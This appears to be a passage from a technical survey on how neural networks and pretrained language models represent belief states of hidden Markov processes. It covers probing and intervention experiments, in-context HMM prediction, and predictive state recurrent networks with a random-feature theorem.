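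Testing the map on held-out sequences would not have revealed the problem, because least squares still recovered the beliefs more than ten times as accurately as ridge regression. The detailed fractal that least squares recovers from this network therefore gets much of its precision from directions that the output does not depend on. The ridge map produces a visibly distorted triangle, but the network does use it. Emneby and colleagues chose $\lambda$ by its effect on the output, and recommend doing so in general.

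Even the successful intervention shows only that the network uses roughly these directions to make its next prediction, because it took place just before the output and the belief in Mess3 determines the next prediction. An equivalent test for Random-Random-XOR would change the state at one position and check the predictions several symbols later. The dimension counts in the factored experiments are less exposed to this problem because they measure where most of the variance lies and do not rely on directions with almost none.

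### Hidden Markov models in pretrained language models

The networks described so far learned a single known process during training. A pretrained language model has a harder task when its prompt contains a sequence from an HMM it has never seen, because it has to work out the process and track its state at the same time. *Pre-trained Large Language Models Learn to Predict Hidden Markov Models In-context* (Dai, Gao and colleagues, 2025) found that such models still approach the best possible accuracy without further training. *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs* (Dai, Gao and colleagues, July 2026) looked for the algorithm behind this ability.

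They gave 12 open models, with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, sequences of up to 4,096 symbols from 75 HMMs with four hidden states. They compared the models' predictions with those of several known methods, including the spectral algorithm, which builds observable operators from counts of pairs and triples, and *window predictors*, which fit weights to the last few symbols. No method's predictions matched the models' on every HMM. Expectation-maximisation was the easiest to rule out as a match because it predicted much better than the models on short sequences.

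Dai and colleagues then proved that a transformer can carry out the other methods. For the spectral algorithm, some choice of weights makes a transformer estimate the tables, form the operators and update the state symbol by symbol, with a number of layers that grows only with the logarithm of the sequence length. The proof shows that suitable weights exist, but not that training finds them. When they trained a small transformer on one three-state HMM, the result was simpler. A single layer with one attention head was enough, its attention was concentrated on a few recent symbols, and its output weights were almost identical to those of the best linear predictor from the last eight symbols.

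They also examined a real language model, Qwen-3-1.7B. At each layer, they kept only the directions in which the activations varied most and fitted a ridge regression from these to the state that each method would have at that point. They then altered the activations so that the regression would predict the state from a different sequence, and checked whether the model's next prediction changed to match.

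A linear map using 243 directions could recover the exact belief almost perfectly from the second layer onwards. But in an HMM with slow transitions and noisy symbols, changes to the first three layers had no effect on the prediction, even when Dai and colleagues replaced the entire activation vector at that position. Changes to later layers did affect it, and those based on the window predictor's state had a stronger effect than any others, including those based on the spectral algorithm. In an HMM whose latest symbol nearly reveals the hidden state, all the methods had strong effects, since they make almost the same predictions. Results from a smaller model, OLMo-2-1B, show the risk of relying on the regression alone. The exact belief could also be recovered from its activations, but the model predicted poorly, and no change to the activations moved its predictions in the right direction.

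Dai and colleagues conclude that the models approximate optimal prediction with a finite window whose weights they fit to the prompt, even where a longer memory would do better. A transformer could compute the spectral algorithm's observable operators, but the tests on Qwen favour the finite window. That evidence is somewhat indirect, because each method's state determines its next prediction and the test measures only that prediction. The test can show which method's predictions the model's internal state most resembles, but other computations might lead to the same predictions.

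The sequences in these prompts are still artificial. *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (Jerpelea, 2026) uses text closer to real writing. A language model wrote 400,000 short documents while Jerpelea pushed its activations in one of eight unrelated directions, chosen by a hidden Markov chain. The chain's eight states formed a ring, and at each token it stayed in its current state with probability 0.95 or moved to a neighbouring one. Because the writing model's probabilities are known, the exact belief about the hidden state can be computed.

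Jerpelea then trained a new transformer with 110 million parameters on these documents. A ridge regression from its activations to the exact belief had an $R^2$ of 0.49. The state the regression rated most probable was correct 58 per cent of the time, compared with 76 per cent for an observer with the exact belief. Most of this fit does not require knowing how the chain moves. A second transformer, trained on text whose chain could jump from any state to any other, reached an $R^2$ of 0.41 on the same documents. The difference of 0.08 disappeared before the first move in each document, where knowing the ring does not help. This supports the idea that the first transformer had learned the ring, but the effect is small compared with that of recognising the current direction from recent words.

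The hidden variables behind ordinary language are not known, so researchers cannot compute an exact belief state for comparison. *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) searches large pretrained models for groups of features arranged in triangles or their higher-dimensional equivalents. It finds some candidates but describes the results as preliminary.

### Networks designed around predictive states

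A designer can build a predictive state into a network instead of looking for one after training. Downey, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Predictive State Recurrent Neural Networks*, gave a recurrent network an update modelled on Bayes' rule, which multiplies entries of the old state by features of the new observation. Two-stage regression supplies the starting weights, and ordinary gradient training improves them. The networks predicted better than several popular alternatives on all four datasets tested. Venkatraman, Rhinehart and colleagues (2017), in *Predictive-State Decoders*, kept standard recurrent networks but also trained them to predict future observations from their state, which improved the results and required less data. *Recurrent Predictive State Policy Networks* (2018) used a predictive state to track the environment for an agent that learns from rewards.

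More recent designs may drop the link to observable events. *VJEPA* (Huang, 2026) describes its network, which predicts its own future representations, as a neural PSR, and tests it only on a small simulated system. The entries of a PSR's state are predictions about events an observer can check. A prediction of a learned representation has this property only if the representation keeps everything relevant about the observations.

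A designer who wants checkable predictions has to choose them, like the core tests of a linear PSR. Wieck-Sosa and Shalizi show that random choices work too, and that the number needed depends on the dimension of the set of predictive states instead of the rank. Let $x_1,\dots,x_{m+1}$ be the next $m+1$ observations, and define $k$ random features of them by

$$\varphi_i(x)=\cos\Big(\sum_{j=1}^{m+1}\Omega_{ij}\cdot x_j+\alpha_i\Big),\qquad i=1,\dots,k,$$

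where the $\Omega_{ij}$ have independent normal entries and the $\alpha_i$ are random angles. The representation of a history is the list of expected values of these features, given the history. If the predictive states have dimension $p$ and $k$ is at least $2p+1$, then with probability one any two different predictive states give different lists.

The number $2p+1$ comes from counting equations. A pair of states has $2p$ coordinates. Requiring a feature to have the same expected value in both states gives one equation in these coordinates, and $2p+1$ random equations in $2p$ unknowns normally have no solution in which the states differ. For $p=1$, the list of expected feature values traces out a curve as the state varies. A random curve in a plane often crosses itself, but one in three dimensions generally does not.

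The theorem has three conditions. The set of states must be bounded, closed, and describable by finitely many polynomial equations and inequalities. Different states must give different distributions over the next $m+1$ observations. These distributions must be analytic functions of the state, which means they vary very smoothly with it.

For example, the earlier source that tosses a coin of uniformly random bias has infinite rank, so it has no finite linear PSR. But after an infinite past, its predictive state is the coin's bias, a single number, so three random features are enough. The beliefs of Mess3 lie in a triangle, so $p=2$ and the theorem guarantees that five features are enough, though three core tests would do. The theorem's advantage is that one can choose the features knowing nothing about the process except a bound on $p$.

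Wieck-Sosa and Shalizi turn this into a two-step method. A recurrent network learns to predict the random features from the history, and a second network then learns the distribution of the next observation from those predictions. Because $p$ is unknown in practice, they tune the number of features. They prove that the method can learn faster when the states have a lower dimension, and test it on simulated data and on data from the worm *C. elegans*.

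The theorem guarantees that different states have different lists of expected values, but it sets no minimum distance between those lists. Two states with clearly different futures may have almost equal lists, so a small error in the first network's predictions can cause one state to be mistaken for the other.
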